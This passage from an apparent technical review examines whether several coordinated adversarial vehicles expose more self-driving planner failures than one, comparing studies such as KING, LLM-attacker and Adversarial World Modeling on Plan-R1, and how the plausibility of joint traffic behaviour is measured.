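Whether extra adversaries cause more crashes also depends on how long the search runs. KING needed 10.0 seconds of computing to find collisions on half the routes with one adversary, 7.0 seconds with two and 6.4 seconds with four. A tester who stopped after seven seconds would have concluded that four adversaries cause more crashes than one, but after 180 seconds one adversary had caused more crashes than four. Extra adversaries seem to have sped up the search for easy crashes while making difficult ones harder to find.

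The scenes also differed in traffic. Every car except the ego vehicle was an adversary, so scenes with four adversaries had four times as many other cars as scenes with one. An extra car can change the outcome even if it keeps its original route, because the ego vehicle may slow down behind it and avoid a collision. The worst-case argument therefore doesn't apply here.

*ScenePilot* (2026) partly tested the effect of traffic by keeping one adversary at an unprotected left turn and adding ordinary cars that had no part in the attack. The average collision rate of three driving policies was 89% with no added cars and 91% with either 30 or 50. Traffic alone apparently made little difference, although the initial 89% left little room for an increase.

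Hanselmann and colleagues also had a rule-based expert drive the scenes with four adversaries. It found no safe course in about 20% of all scenes, so it could avoid roughly three quarters of the crashes. Unlike a planner using cameras, the expert knew the true state of the traffic and could forecast the adversaries accurately. Hanselmann and colleagues give this share only for four adversaries, so it's unclear whether crashes become harder to avoid as the number of adversaries rises.

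### Choosing attackers instead of adding them

*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) applied KING to recorded city traffic with up to 32 road users per scene. KING succeeded in 49.0% of the previously collision-free scenes, compared with about 80% in CARLA. The planner and simulator also differed, but Yin and colleagues attributed some of the difficulty to how KING chooses and steers adversaries.

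KING tends to keep using whichever car is closest in the first round of the search as the attacker, even if that car is standing still and a moving car would be a better choice. Its gradient can also push a car that is ahead of the ego vehicle further away, so that the car swings left and right when braking would have caused a collision. Cars behind the ego vehicle tend to run into it, which the planner often cannot prevent.

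Yin and colleagues excluded stationary cars and cars that spent most of the scene directly behind the ego vehicle. They also blocked steering changes that sent a car in front of the ego vehicle further off course. The success rate rose to 60.4%. The new search found more crashes even though it had fewer cars and manoeuvres available, so KING must have missed some crashes within its search space. However, the planner was weak, colliding in 25.5% of the unaltered scenes, and Yin and colleagues did not measure how many of the new crashes it could have avoided.

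*LLM-attacker* compares choosing better attackers with adding more of them. Its language model writes and refines a function that ranks cars by how well they could attack. The table shows collision rates for a driver trained by reinforcement learning in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Choice of attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.1% | 26.9% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
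| Shortest time-to-collision | 37.9% | 45.4% | 50.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Language model's function | 45.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

One well-chosen attacker caused more crashes than five random ones. This supports the view that a few good adversaries find most failures, at least when the attackers don't cooperate. *LLM-attacker* chooses each attacker's path independently, so adding attackers doesn't make the search much harder, and its computing time can grow with them, from 0.20 to 0.54 seconds per scene. The collision rate stopped rising after three attackers, even without the handicaps that affected AdvSim.

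Adding a second attacker raised the collision rate from 63.5% to 90.4% when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, but by only 5.8 points when the ego vehicle could react. Tests in which the ego vehicle can't respond are therefore likely to exaggerate the value of extra adversaries.

### When adversaries learn together

The clearest increase in failures comes from Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*. They used a reinforcement learning method called STARS to train up to three adversaries together. The adversaries gained 10 points when the ego vehicle hit anyone, but lost 10.5 for a lane change or for excessive acceleration. Causing a crash by swerving therefore lost them more points than it gained, which encouraged them to cause crashes through their speed and position instead.

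The success rates in the table are averages over a highway, a merge and a roundabout. Value iteration calculates the best action for each state of a simplified traffic model, and its robust version allows for errors in that model. PPO and D3QN are policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Driver under test | One adversary | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 26.9% | 57.7% | 62.1% |
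| Robust value iteration | 30.8% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| D3QN | 9.7% | 16.0% | 36.7% |
| PPO | 1.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

Three adversaries did better than one in all 12 combinations of driver and road. In one attack, one adversary drove ahead of D3QN and another beside it, and D3QN crashed while trying to pass between them. At the merge, one adversary never made PPO crash, but two did in 3.2% of runs and three in 4.2%.

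This comparison avoids one weakness of the KING experiment, because Liu, Mu and colleagues replaced an unused adversary with an ordinary car instead of removing it. Their adversaries could also learn to work together over many training episodes, whereas AdvSim had 75 attempts at each scene. But they don't report how much training each number of adversaries received, or how often the drivers crashed without any adversaries. They also did not replay the crashes with individual adversaries driving normally, so they did not establish that the crashes needed several adversaries. The drivers they tested were simple even for 2021. Nie and colleagues have since applied two-adversary attacks to Plan-R1, a newer learned planner.

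### Did ScenGE's helpers get in each other's way?

ScenGE, which adds helper cars to one main threat, caused collisions in 80.3% of runs with two helpers, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. Every scene had ten background cars, so the amount of traffic did not change. The gain from two helpers to four is small enough to be chance. The drop from four to six is about twice its standard error if the 800 scenes are independent, but they are variations on 80 routes, which makes the drop less certain.

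Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that six helpers interfere with one another, replacing a precise threat with chaotic behaviour that is easy to avoid. They add that this odd behaviour may make the driver under test more cautious. Interference is plausible because the cost function draws every helper towards the ego vehicle and the same line of sight, with no term to keep them apart. If interference is the cause, a better cost function might remove the decline.

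The evidence for the explanation is an overall driving score, where higher is better. The score was 55.1 with two helpers, 49.9 with four and 56.1 with six. But it includes collisions, so it tends to rise when crashes become rarer for any reason. Better evidence would come from counting contacts between helpers and measuring the ego vehicle's speed. Many contacts would support the idea that the helpers interfere with each other, and a lower speed would support the idea that the ego vehicle becomes more cautious. Returning two of the six helpers to their normal paths would show whether those two had spoiled the attack.

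ScenGE's search could not have detected the problem because it optimises the helpers' paths from recorded trajectories before the test, without running the driver to see how it reacts. Leaving two helpers' paths unchanged would have reproduced a four-helper attack, but the search could not predict that this would cause more crashes.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Single-actor and joint tests should use the same planner, starting scenes, number of cars and limits on each adversary's motion. Unused adversaries should drive normally, and every adversary should always be allowed to keep its recorded path. The joint search can then start from the best single-actor attack, which guarantees that it never ends with a lower loss than that attack.

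The single-actor search should be free to choose among the same cars. Otherwise, a second adversary can appear valuable merely because it was a better attacker than the first. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the worst losses from altering each car alone, and $V_{12}$ is the worst loss from altering both, the pair gain splits into two parts:

$$V_{12}-V_1=\underbrace{\max(V_1,V_2)-V_1}_{\text{better choice of attacker}}+\underbrace{V_{12}-\max(V_1,V_2)}_{\text{joint effect}}$$

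Suppose one car can cause a crash in 30 of 100 scenes, a second car can cause a crash in 12 other scenes, and five more scenes produce a crash only when both cars are perturbed. Adding the second car raises the collision rate by 17 points, but only five of those points depend on a joint attack.

Both searches also need the same total number of simulator runs, including those used to choose attackers. Comparing them at a single run limit can still favour one search, as KING's results show, so testers should report the collision rate at several limits and continue until it stops rising. Both searches must also use the same definition of failure. Wang, Xiong and colleagues warn that uncontrolled collisions among several vehicles can inflate an attack's apparent success.

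Testers should publish the outcome for each scene and use enough scenes to detect small differences. A tester would need about 1,400 scenes for each number of adversaries to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 30% to 35%, if each number were tested on different scenes. Running the single-actor and joint attacks on the same scenes usually requires fewer scenes and identifies those where only the joint attack succeeded.

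## Whether planners that withstand one adversary fail against two

A planner may handle each adversary in a scene separately and still fail when two act together. In July 2026, Nie and colleagues came close to testing this with a method they call Adversarial World Modeling. They attacked one recent planner, Plan-R1, with one adversary and then with two, using the same scenes and traffic model. Plan-R1's score fell slightly with one adversary and much further with two. They published average scores but not the number of scenes that Plan-R1 passed against one adversary and failed against two.

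### Turning a traffic model into an attacker

The method starts from a learned traffic model that works like a language model. At each step, the model picks a short movement for every car from a vocabulary of 1,024 and adds those movements to its input for the next step. Nie and colleagues trained it on 900,000 nuPlan scenes to imitate ordinary drivers. Plan-R1 drives the ego vehicle using a separate network of the same design.

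To make a car attack, they change its role, $\rho_i$, from background to attacker. The network then adds learned vectors for that role at two points:

$$\tilde h_i=h_i+E_{\text{agent}}(\rho_i),\qquad \ell_i=D\big(k_i+E_{\text{dec}}(\rho_i)\big)$$

The first vector changes $h_i$, the network's internal description of car $i$, which affects how the car responds to the road and the traffic. The second changes $k_i$, the car's state just before the output layer $D$, which affects the scores $\ell_i$ that determine its next movement. The vectors for the background role start at zero, so a scene without attackers runs exactly as it would in the ordinary traffic model before training begins.

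An attacker made this way is reactive, because it picks each movement after the ego vehicle's last one. It uses only movements found in real driving, although a series of them can still add up to strange behaviour. The tester can also switch an attacker back to normal driving without removing it from the road. Wachi, by contrast, tested each adversary's contribution in 2019 by removing cars, which also freed the space they occupied.

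### Choosing a first adversary and a partner

The program first runs the scene with every car driving normally. It scores the threat from each car at each moment, based on how close the car is to the ego vehicle, how soon their paths would meet, and whether the car is blocking or cutting in. It subtracts penalties for impossible motion, leaving the road and hitting fixed objects. The car with the highest score goes onto a shortlist of at most five. Another car can join only if it adds enough threat at moments when the listed cars pose less:

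$$\tilde r_i(t)=\max\Big(r_i(t)-\max_{j\in S}r_j(t),\;0\Big)$$

where $r_i(t)$ is the threat from car $i$ at time $t$ and $S$ is the shortlist so far. On average, about three cars make the list.

This rule may discard the most useful partners. Suppose one car brakes hard ahead of the ego vehicle while another pulls alongside it in the next lane. If the second car is the smaller threat throughout, it adds nothing under this formula and so stays off the list, even though it would block the lane the ego vehicle needs to escape.

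A small network then picks the first adversary from the shortlist. The program reruns the scene with that car attacking, and a second network, the pair ranker, picks the partner predicted to add the most damage. A third network, the calibrator, determines whether to use that partner. In closed-loop tests, the program repeats these choices as the scene unfolds, with at most two attackers at a time.

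### Pair gain and credit

Let $U_s(A)$ be the planner's utility in scene $s$ when the cars in the set $A$ attack. Utility rises with progress and falls with collisions and other unsafe driving. If $i$ is the first adversary and $j$ its partner, the pair gain is

$$G_s=U_s(\{i\})-U_s(\{i,j\})$$

In an invented scene, the planner's utility is 0.98 in normal traffic, 0.95 when only the first car attacks, 0.96 when only the partner attacks, and 0.85 when both do. The pair gain is 0.10, the drop from 0.95 to 0.85. The cars lower utility by 0.03 and 0.02 when they attack separately, a total of 0.05, but by 0.13 when they attack together, so 0.08 of the loss comes from the combination.

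The pair gain can be positive even when a failure doesn't need both cars, because the partner may be the better attacker. The tester therefore also has to run the partner alone.

Nie and colleagues do this when they assign credit during training. They switch each attacker back to normal while the other continues, and then switch both back:

$$\Delta_i=U_s(A\setminus\{i\})-U_s(A),\qquad \Delta_{\text{team}}=U_s(\varnothing)-U_s(A)$$

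In the example, the first car's individual credit is 0.11, the partner's is 0.10, and the team credit is 0.13. Each attacker's reward is a weighted sum of its individual credit and the team credit. The individual credits add up to more than the total damage because both include the joint effect. The same figures give the Shapley split, a standard way to divide a joint result fairly, which assigns 0.07 to the first car and 0.06 to the partner.

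Nie and colleagues' attack was much stronger when they trained it with individual and team credit instead of giving every candidate attacker the same reward. It reduced Plan-R1's closed-loop score from 75.86 to 71.71 with individual and team credit, but only to 75.10 when every attacker got the same reward.

A partner can weaken an attack, for example by slowing the ego vehicle so that the first adversary misses it. The calibrator therefore learns to predict the probability $p$ that the pair gain is positive. The best rule also takes the size of the gains and losses into account, and admits the partner when

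$$p>\frac{m_-}{m_++m_-}$$

where $m_+$ is the average gain when the partner helps and $m_-$ is the average loss when it doesn't. If these are 0.10 and 0.02, the program should admit any partner with more than a 17% chance of helping. Nie and colleagues used a threshold of 0.45 when training the planner, which is right only if gains and losses are about the same size.

The partner helped in about 34% of scenes, and the calibrator admitted a partner in about the same share. Admitting partners at random in 34% of scenes would produce the same match, so the matching rates don't show that the calibrator chose the right scenes. The partner also didn't necessarily cause Plan-R1 to fail in 34% of scenes. Any positive gain counts as help, however small, and some gains are due to chance because the traffic model picks movements partly at random.

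### One adversary against two on Plan-R1

The main comparison used Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult nuPlan scenes. The displacement error in the table is the average distance between where the traffic model put the cars and where they were in the recording.

| Traffic | Plan-R1's closed-loop score | Scenes with a pair | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.86 | none | 1.04 |
| One adversary | 74.40 | none | 1.38 |
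| Partner joins if predicted to help | 71.71 | 34% | 1.55 |
| Two adversaries forced | 69.60 | 100% | 2.35 |
| Partner chosen without the pair ranker | 73.60 | 76% | 1.45 |

The first adversary lowered Plan-R1's score by 1.46 points, and forcing a second lowered it by another 4.80, more than three times as much. This is the strongest evidence so far that a second adversary matters. The planner and scenes stayed the same, the remaining cars drove normally, and the adversaries were trained to work together. The choice of partner also mattered. Without the pair ranker, the program used pairs in 76% of scenes but lowered the score by only 0.80 points more than a single adversary did.

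Some of the extra damage may come from the adversaries driving more unusually rather than from their cooperation. Forcing the attack to use two adversaries instead of one raised the displacement error from 1.38 to 2.35. Normal traffic already has an error of 1.04, so the part due to the attack nearly quadrupled, from 0.34 to 1.31, while the number of adversaries doubled. A fair comparison would let each adversary stray equally far from normal driving in both tests.

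A stronger single-adversary attack may also have been possible. The program chose one attacker per scene instead of trying each of the other cars. Nie and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the adversaries for each row of the table. An adversary trained with a partner on a shared reward may attack less well alone than one trained alone.

The score doesn't show how many scenes Plan-R1 failed because of the second adversary. A loss of 4.80 points could mean that 13 of the 272 scenes went from a perfect score to zero, or that about 42 otherwise perfect scenes failed only the time-to-collision check, without a crash. Nie and colleagues did not publish the collision sub-scores for one and two adversaries separately.

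The result of 71.71 is hard to interpret because the number of active adversaries differs between tests. The calibrator admitted a partner in 34% of scenes, for an average of 1.34 attackers, but an average of 1.92 adversaries were active against Plan-R1 in the closed-loop simulator. One possible reason is that the selection is repeated as the scene unfolds, so a partner rejected at the start can join later. The drop to 71.71 therefore isn't evidence that using pairs in a third of scenes is enough to cause most of the damage.

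The simulator also rejected about half of the proposed updates as infeasible, compared with 6% in normal traffic. A car whose update is rejected drives normally for that step. If rejections affected the two adversaries independently, both would attack together in only about a quarter of steps. A car that briefly stops blocking may reopen the escape lane, so a steadier joint attack might have done more harm. However, the adversaries often relied on movements that the simulator classed as invalid.

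In shorter tests that ran in the traffic model without the full simulator, the second adversary added less than the first. One adversary lowered the average reward from 0.984 to 0.972, and two lowered it to 0.965. A held-out version of the adversary roughly doubled both losses, leaving their ratio almost unchanged. The value of a second adversary evidently depends on how the tester measures it.

### Seven planners in attacked traffic

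Nie and colleagues also tested seven planners on Test14-hard, in normal traffic and against the adaptive attack. AWM-Planner is the version of Plan-R1 that they trained against the attacks. PLUTO, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are learned planners from other teams, and the planners in the last two rows are rule-based. The three right-hand columns show how the sub-scores changed under attack.

| Planner | Score, normal | Score, attacked | Progress | Time-to-collision | Collision |
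|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM-Planner | 77.67 | 74.53 | −4.53 | −2.57 | −1.84 |
| PLUTO | 76.63 | 73.60 | −6.36 | −3.40 | −0.40 |
| Plan-R1 | 75.86 | 71.71 | −5.10 | −6.25 | −0.91 |
| Diffusion Planner | 70.81 | 68.10 | −3.81 | −3.84 | −1.07 |
| PlanTF | 69.62 | 66.89 | −4.32 | −4.05 | +0.74 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.45 | 64.20 | −3.60 | −1.47 | +1.29 |
| IDM with MOBIL | 55.64 | 53.21 | −4.59 | −3.31 | −0.36 |
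| Mean | 70.24 | 67.46 | −4.62 | −3.56 | −0.36 |

Every planner lost points, including the five that had no part in training the adversary or learning from it. Those five lost 2.4 points on average, compared with 4.15 for Plan-R1, the planner the adversary trained against. The attack therefore exploits some weaknesses that planners share and others specific to Plan-R1.

The attack mostly slowed the planners and caused near misses. The collision sub-score fell by about 0.4 points on average, or roughly one scene out of 272, and two planners collided slightly less than in normal traffic. Plan-R1 failed the time-to-collision check in 17 more scenes. By nuPlan's weights, these failures account for up to 2.0 of the 4.15 points it lost, and slower progress for up to 1.6.

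The attack did not change the ranking of the planners, so a developer choosing between them would have made the same choice from the normal test. The attack could still help to find faults within each planner. In the much smaller test by Pal and colleagues, however, a single adversary reversed the order of two planners.

This test compares normal traffic with attacked traffic, not one adversary with two. Nie and colleagues give separate scores for one and two adversaries only for Plan-R1, so it is unknown whether a second adversary would do as much additional damage to the other six planners.

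### What training against the attacks gained

To train AWM-Planner, Nie and colleagues froze the adversaries and continued training Plan-R1 in normal traffic, against one adversary, and against two. They measured how much worse the planner did than the original Plan-R1 under the same attack, and gave extra weight to the worse of the two attacks. For example, a two-car attack with a 10% chance of admission received 40% of the weight if it was the worse one. Other penalties discouraged the planner from driving worse in normal traffic.

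In the standard nuPlan tests, the score on Test14-hard rose by 2.60 points with replayed traffic (from 77.45 to 80.05) and by 1.28 points with reactive traffic. On randomly chosen scenes, it rose by 0.01 and 0.67 points, respectively. The score on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles and difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes, rose from 56.64 to 58.74.

Much of this improvement also appears without attacks. In the seven-planner test, AWM-Planner beat Plan-R1 by 1.81 points in normal traffic and by 2.82 under attack, so almost two thirds of its lead under attack was already present in normal traffic. AWM-Planner also seems to drive more cautiously. In normal traffic, its collision sub-score was 4.2 points higher than Plan-R1's, but its progress sub-score was 4.3 points lower.

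It is also unclear whether the second adversary was necessary in training, because Nie and colleagues did not train a version against single adversaries only. Using more pairs brought no visible benefit. When they lowered the calibrator's threshold so that pairs appeared in 52% of training scenes instead of 34%, the Test14-hard score fell from 80.05 to 79.20, while repeated training runs with the standard settings varied by about 0.4 points.

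### Other comparisons on the same planners

*LLM-attacker* compared training against one attacker with training against two. It trained four versions of a simple reinforcement-learning driver, then tested them in 100 new scenes with zero, one and two attackers. The table shows the crash rates, averaged over three training runs. The "kinetic field" is a formula that ranks cars by the danger their motion poses.

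| Training scenes | No attackers | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Plus two attackers, chosen by kinetic field | 19.5% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Plus one attacker, chosen by language model's function | 13.3% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Plus two attackers, chosen by language model's function | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

The drivers rank in the same order in all three tests, so the driver that best withstood one attacker also best withstood two. The second attacker raised the crash rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, less than the 9 to 18 points added by the first. Plan-R1 showed the reverse pattern in closed-loop tests. The most likely reasons for the difference are that these attackers plan their paths independently and that the drivers are weak and often crash even in ordinary traffic.

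Training the planner against two attackers instead of one lowered its crash rate by 4.5 percentage points in normal traffic, 4.8 against one attacker and 6.1 against two. The planner also completed 2 to 3 percentage points less of its routes, probably because the harder training made it more conservative. Since it crashed less even without attackers, the improvement looks more like general caution than a specific skill at escaping from two cars.

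Evidence from other teams is weaker. When Liu, Guo and colleagues added helpers to a single adversary, LMDrive's score fell by an amount that could be due to chance. *Challenger* (2025), which generates videos of dangerous traffic, adds a second adversary by rerunning its search on the finished scene. The second search treats the first adversary as part of the surroundings, so the second adversary can adapt to the first but not vice versa, and the attack is never planned jointly.

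Most recent studies of generators don't make this comparison. Zeng and colleagues note in their November 2026 review of earlier work that most methods guide one designated attacker. The two studies with the clearest comparisons, on Plan-R1 and on the four drivers, share several authors at Tongji University, and no independent team has repeated either result.

### The missing experiment

These studies leave out the number that would settle the question: how many avoidable failures occur under a joint attack in scenes where the planner passes every single-actor attack. For each scene $s$, let $F_s^{(1)}$ be 1 if any single-actor attack makes the planner fail and 0 otherwise. Let $F_s^{(2)}$ be 1 if any joint attack does, and let $E_s$ be 1 if the ego vehicle could have avoided that joint failure. The count is

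$$N=\sum_s\big(1-F_s^{(1)}\big)\,F_s^{(2)}\,E_s$$

The first term requires testing an attack by every plausible adversary, not just the most likely one. *LLM-attacker* found that different ways of choosing attackers sometimes produced the same crash rate but caused crashes in different scenes. A planner that withstands the attackers chosen one way may therefore fail against those chosen another way.

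Tests with one adversary and tests with two need equal search effort, because extra searching can do more damage than an extra adversary. In the tests inside the traffic model, Nie and colleagues lowered the average reward by 0.003 with one adversary and by 0.007 with two. Their adaptive attack lowered it by 0.006, but when they generated four versions of that attack and kept the most damaging, the loss rose to 0.024. To equalize the effort for a shortlist of five cars, a tester could give each car 200 simulator runs and each of the ten possible pairs 100, so that both tests use 1,000 runs.

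Even then, the single-actor search will miss some failures, and the joint search may find them and make them look as if they need two adversaries. Suppose that single adversaries can cause failures in 300 of 1,000 scenes, and the single-actor search finds 90% of them. If the joint search finds the other 30 along with 50 failures that do need two adversaries, the tester will count 80. A second single-actor search with different random choices would show how many failures come from extra searching alone. The tester could then search those 80 scenes again for single-actor attacks with ten times as many runs per scene, which would still take fewer runs than the original search.

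The next step is to replay each remaining failure with one adversary switched back to normal driving, and then with only the other switched back. A failure that needs both adversaries should disappear in both cases. Because the traffic model is partly random, the tester should run each replay several times and compare the failure rates. Nie and colleagues already run this kind of replay to assign credit, so they could count such scenes with little new software.

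To check whether a crash was avoidable, the tester can search for an escape path afterwards. STRIVE does this, as does A2CoST, a similar system that Zeng and colleagues describe. The tester should repeat the search with several delays after the first adversary's behaviour becomes visibly unusual. A second planner can provide further evidence. In selected scenes, AWM-Planner reacted earlier than Plan-R1 and avoided a collision or near miss under the same kind of attack. This suggests that Plan-R1's failure was avoidable in those scenes, although reactive adversaries may have behaved differently towards AWM-Planner.

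With 1,000 scenes, 50 such failures would put the rate at 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A count of zero would suggest a rate below about 0.3%, but only if the joint search reliably finds failures where they exist. The tester could check this by adding scenes with a known trap, such as a pedestrian stepping out while a car blocks the only escape lane. If the search finds only 40 of 100 such traps, a count of zero elsewhere is weak evidence that the failure rate is that low.

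The experiment should cover several planners and report $N$ as a share of the scenes each planner passes against single adversaries. Otherwise a weak planner could have a low count because it had already failed most scenes. A planner that never swerves should also have few failures from blocked lanes. Failures that need a second adversary may become more common as planners learn to steer around a single threat.

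## How the plausibility of joint behaviour is judged

A failure that needs two adversaries matters little to a developer if real road users would never behave that way together. Testers check plausibility with measures ranging from simple limits on acceleration to ratings by human drivers. Most of these measures assess each actor separately, so a joint attack can pass them even when the combined behaviour would almost never occur on a real road.

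### Plausible alone, implausible together

The marginal plausibility of a manoeuvre is how often one actor makes it, whatever the others do. Joint plausibility is how often several actors make particular manoeuvres in the same scene. Knowing the first leaves the second wide open. If two cars brake hard with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability $p_{12}$ that both do so can lie anywhere in this range:

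$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;p_{12}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\,p_2)$$

If each of two cars brakes hard in 1% of scenes, both may brake hard in anywhere from 0% to 1% of scenes. If the drivers act independently, both do so in 0.01% of scenes, or one in 10,000.

A shared cause can make two cars brake hard together far more often than they would if they acted independently. Suppose there is debris on the road in 0.5% of scenes, and each car brakes hard 90% of the time when there is debris and 0.55% of the time when there isn't. Each car then brakes hard in about 1% of scenes, but both do so in 0.41%, which is 41 times the figure for independent drivers. A siren or a closed lane can have the same effect. Three cars that box in the ego vehicle may therefore look coordinated when they are only responding to the same thing.

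The cause has to be in the scene, however. If a tester makes two cars brake together but leaves out the debris, their behaviour is less plausible. The failure may also be harder to avoid, because the debris would have warned a planner that could see it.

Assuming that road users act independently can also make a combination look too likely. Suppose two cars drive on either side of an empty gap in the middle lane, and each moves into such a gap in 30% of scenes. Multiplying the two rates gives a 9% chance that both move in at once, but the real chance is close to zero because the drivers can see each other.

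Recordings can settle some of these questions, but only for common combinations. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, has 486,995 training scenes. In that many scenes, the expected number in which two independent cars brake hard together is about 49, compared with about 2,000 for the two cars in the debris example and 0.5 for three independent cars. Many of the scenes overlap, so the number of separate events would be smaller.

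### Limits on motion, roads and collisions

Limits on acceleration and turning exclude movements a vehicle could not physically make. They apply to each actor separately, so they can't detect implausible coordination. For example, four cars can box in the ego vehicle without any of them accelerating or braking at more than 2 m/s².

ScenGE applies a softer version of such a limit by penalising abrupt changes in its helpers' motion. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, the helpers' paths became visibly unstable and the collision rate fell slightly, from 82.0% to 80.2%. The penalty makes each helper drive smoothly but doesn't constrain how the helpers drive relative to one another.

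Using the map to check that actors stay on the road rules out a car that mounts the pavement to reach the ego vehicle. It still allows two cars to enter a junction at full speed from crossing directions, because both are on the road. The check also produces false alarms. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset. The usual automatic checks flagged 16.3% of the trajectories as leaving the road and 4.2% as including a collision. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, because the recordings show ordinary driving.

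AdvSim forbids collisions among the other actors, which is the first check that depends on how they move relative to each other. But this still allows cars to miss each other by a few centimetres at high speed, and drivers to behave as if they knew the future. For example, when a search adjusts complete paths, one car can start to move aside a second before another begins to cut in. Real drivers would do this only if they had agreed on it beforehand.

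A strict ban on collisions also has a drawback. Real drivers hit each other, and a crash ahead is one ordinary way for several cars to become dangerous at once. A low collision rate is also weak evidence of realism because, as Montali and colleagues point out, a simulator can reach a rate of zero by keeping its actors still.

### Distance from recorded paths

Displacement error, the average distance from the recorded positions, catches large departures that a speed limit or map check would miss. Montali and colleagues consider it a limited measure of realism because a driver usually has several reasonable options and the recording shows only one. Averaging over a busy scene also hides large deviations by individual cars. If one car out of 20 strays by 10 metres, the average rises by only 0.5 metres.

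A worse problem for joint behaviour is that a less consistent scene can score better. Suppose an adversary brakes and strays an average of 5 metres from its recorded path, and the car behind it brakes too and strays an average of 4 metres. The average for the two cars is 4.5 metres. If the car behind had kept to its recorded path and driven straight through the adversary, the average would have been 2.5 metres.

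Researchers who forecast movement have studied a similar problem. A forecasting program usually produces several possible futures for a scene, and the standard test keeps the best one for each actor. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, compared this with a test that keeps the best future for the whole scene. If $e_n^{(k)}$ is the error for actor $n$ in future $k$, and there are $N$ actors, the two measures are

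$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\min_{k}\,e_n^{(k)}\qquad\qquad \text{JADE}=\min_{k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}e_n^{(k)}$$

ADE chooses the best future for each car separately and then averages over the cars, while JADE averages over the cars in each future and then chooses the best future. This is their only difference, but it can greatly affect the score. Suppose that in the recording one car merges and a second slows down to let it in. In the program's first predicted future, the first car merges but the second keeps its speed, so they crash. In its second, the first car waits but the second slows down anyway. If each wrong prediction is 6 metres off, ADE is zero because each car's motion is right in one of the futures. JADE is 3 metres because each future has one car right and the other 6 metres off.

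Weng and colleagues tested existing programs on recordings of pedestrians, with 20 predicted futures per scene, and found that the joint error was often twice the per-actor error. They also retrained one program to reduce both errors. Its joint error was 7% lower than that of the previous best program, and its rate of collisions between predicted pedestrians was 16% lower.

Judging each actor separately can favour the less consistent program. In *Scene Transformer* (2021), a version trained to predict all actors jointly had a higher per-actor error than one that predicted each separately, and the joint version's error grew with the number of actors. In *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024), scenes assembled from each actor's most accurate predicted path scored well on distance but badly on collisions. Per-actor error is still the usual measure in research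 on human movement, according to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025).

### Traffic statistics and the Sim Agents score

A tester can also compare simulated and recorded traffic statistically, which lets actors depart from their recorded paths. The self-driving company Waymo introduced the best-known measure through a public competition in 2023. Under the current rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. In each version, it moves every car, cyclist and pedestrian together, ten times a second.

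The simulator must treat Waymo's own vehicle separately from the rest of the traffic, so that developers can later pair the traffic with new driving software. At each step, the vehicle and the traffic may each use everything that has happened so far, but not the other's next move. The same rule would be useful in joint attacks, because it prevents adversaries from responding to something the ego vehicle hasn't done yet.

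The score covers ten features. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: whether a road user collides with anything, its distance to the nearest object, and its time-to-collision. Three relate to the map: whether the road user leaves the road, how far it is from the road's edge, and whether it runs a red light. Waymo added the red-light feature in 2025 and now calculates time-to-collision only for vehicles. It held no formal competition in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards.

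For each road user and each feature, a program makes a histogram of the values in the 32 simulated futures. It then looks up how likely the recorded values were. In simplified form, the result for feature $k$ and the final score are

$$m_k=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\hat p_k(f_{k,t})\Big)\qquad\qquad \text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,m_k$$

Here $f_{k,t}$ is the recorded value at time $t$, $\hat p_k$ is its probability according to the histogram, $w_k$ is the feature's weight, and $m_k$ is averaged over road users before it enters the sum. Collisions and departures from the road count once per future, however long they last. A simulator scores well if the recorded behaviour is typical of what it generates.

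The interaction features make this a better test of joint behaviour than displacement error, because they depend on the actors' relative positions in the same future. But they mostly describe one neighbour at a time. For example, a car with another vehicle 1 metre to its left and an open lane to its right has the same distance to the nearest object as a car with vehicles 1 metre away on both sides. Only the first car has room to swerve.

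The separate histograms also lose information. Suppose that in one simulator, two cars both brake in 16 of the 32 futures and neither brakes in the other 16. In another simulator, the first car brakes alone in 16 futures and the second brakes alone in the other 16. Each car brakes in half of the futures in both simulators, so the motion features are the same. The interaction features differ only if the braking changes the distance to the nearest object or causes a conflict.

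The score depends little on timing. Montali and colleagues chose not to require events to happen at the same moment as in the recording, to give simulators more freedom. That is sensible for ordinary traffic, where it hardly matters whether a driver slows down now or two seconds later. In a joint attack, a two-second difference can determine whether a car is blocking the escape lane when the pedestrian steps out or has already passed.

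### How far the score can judge rare events

With only 32 futures, the score can't distinguish rare behaviour from very rare behaviour. An event that a simulator produces 1% of the time has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 futures, while one it produces 0.01% of the time has a 0.3% chance. If the event never appears, its histogram bin is empty, and the program fills it with a small fixed value. A simulator in which the event is rare then gets the same result as one in which it is impossible.

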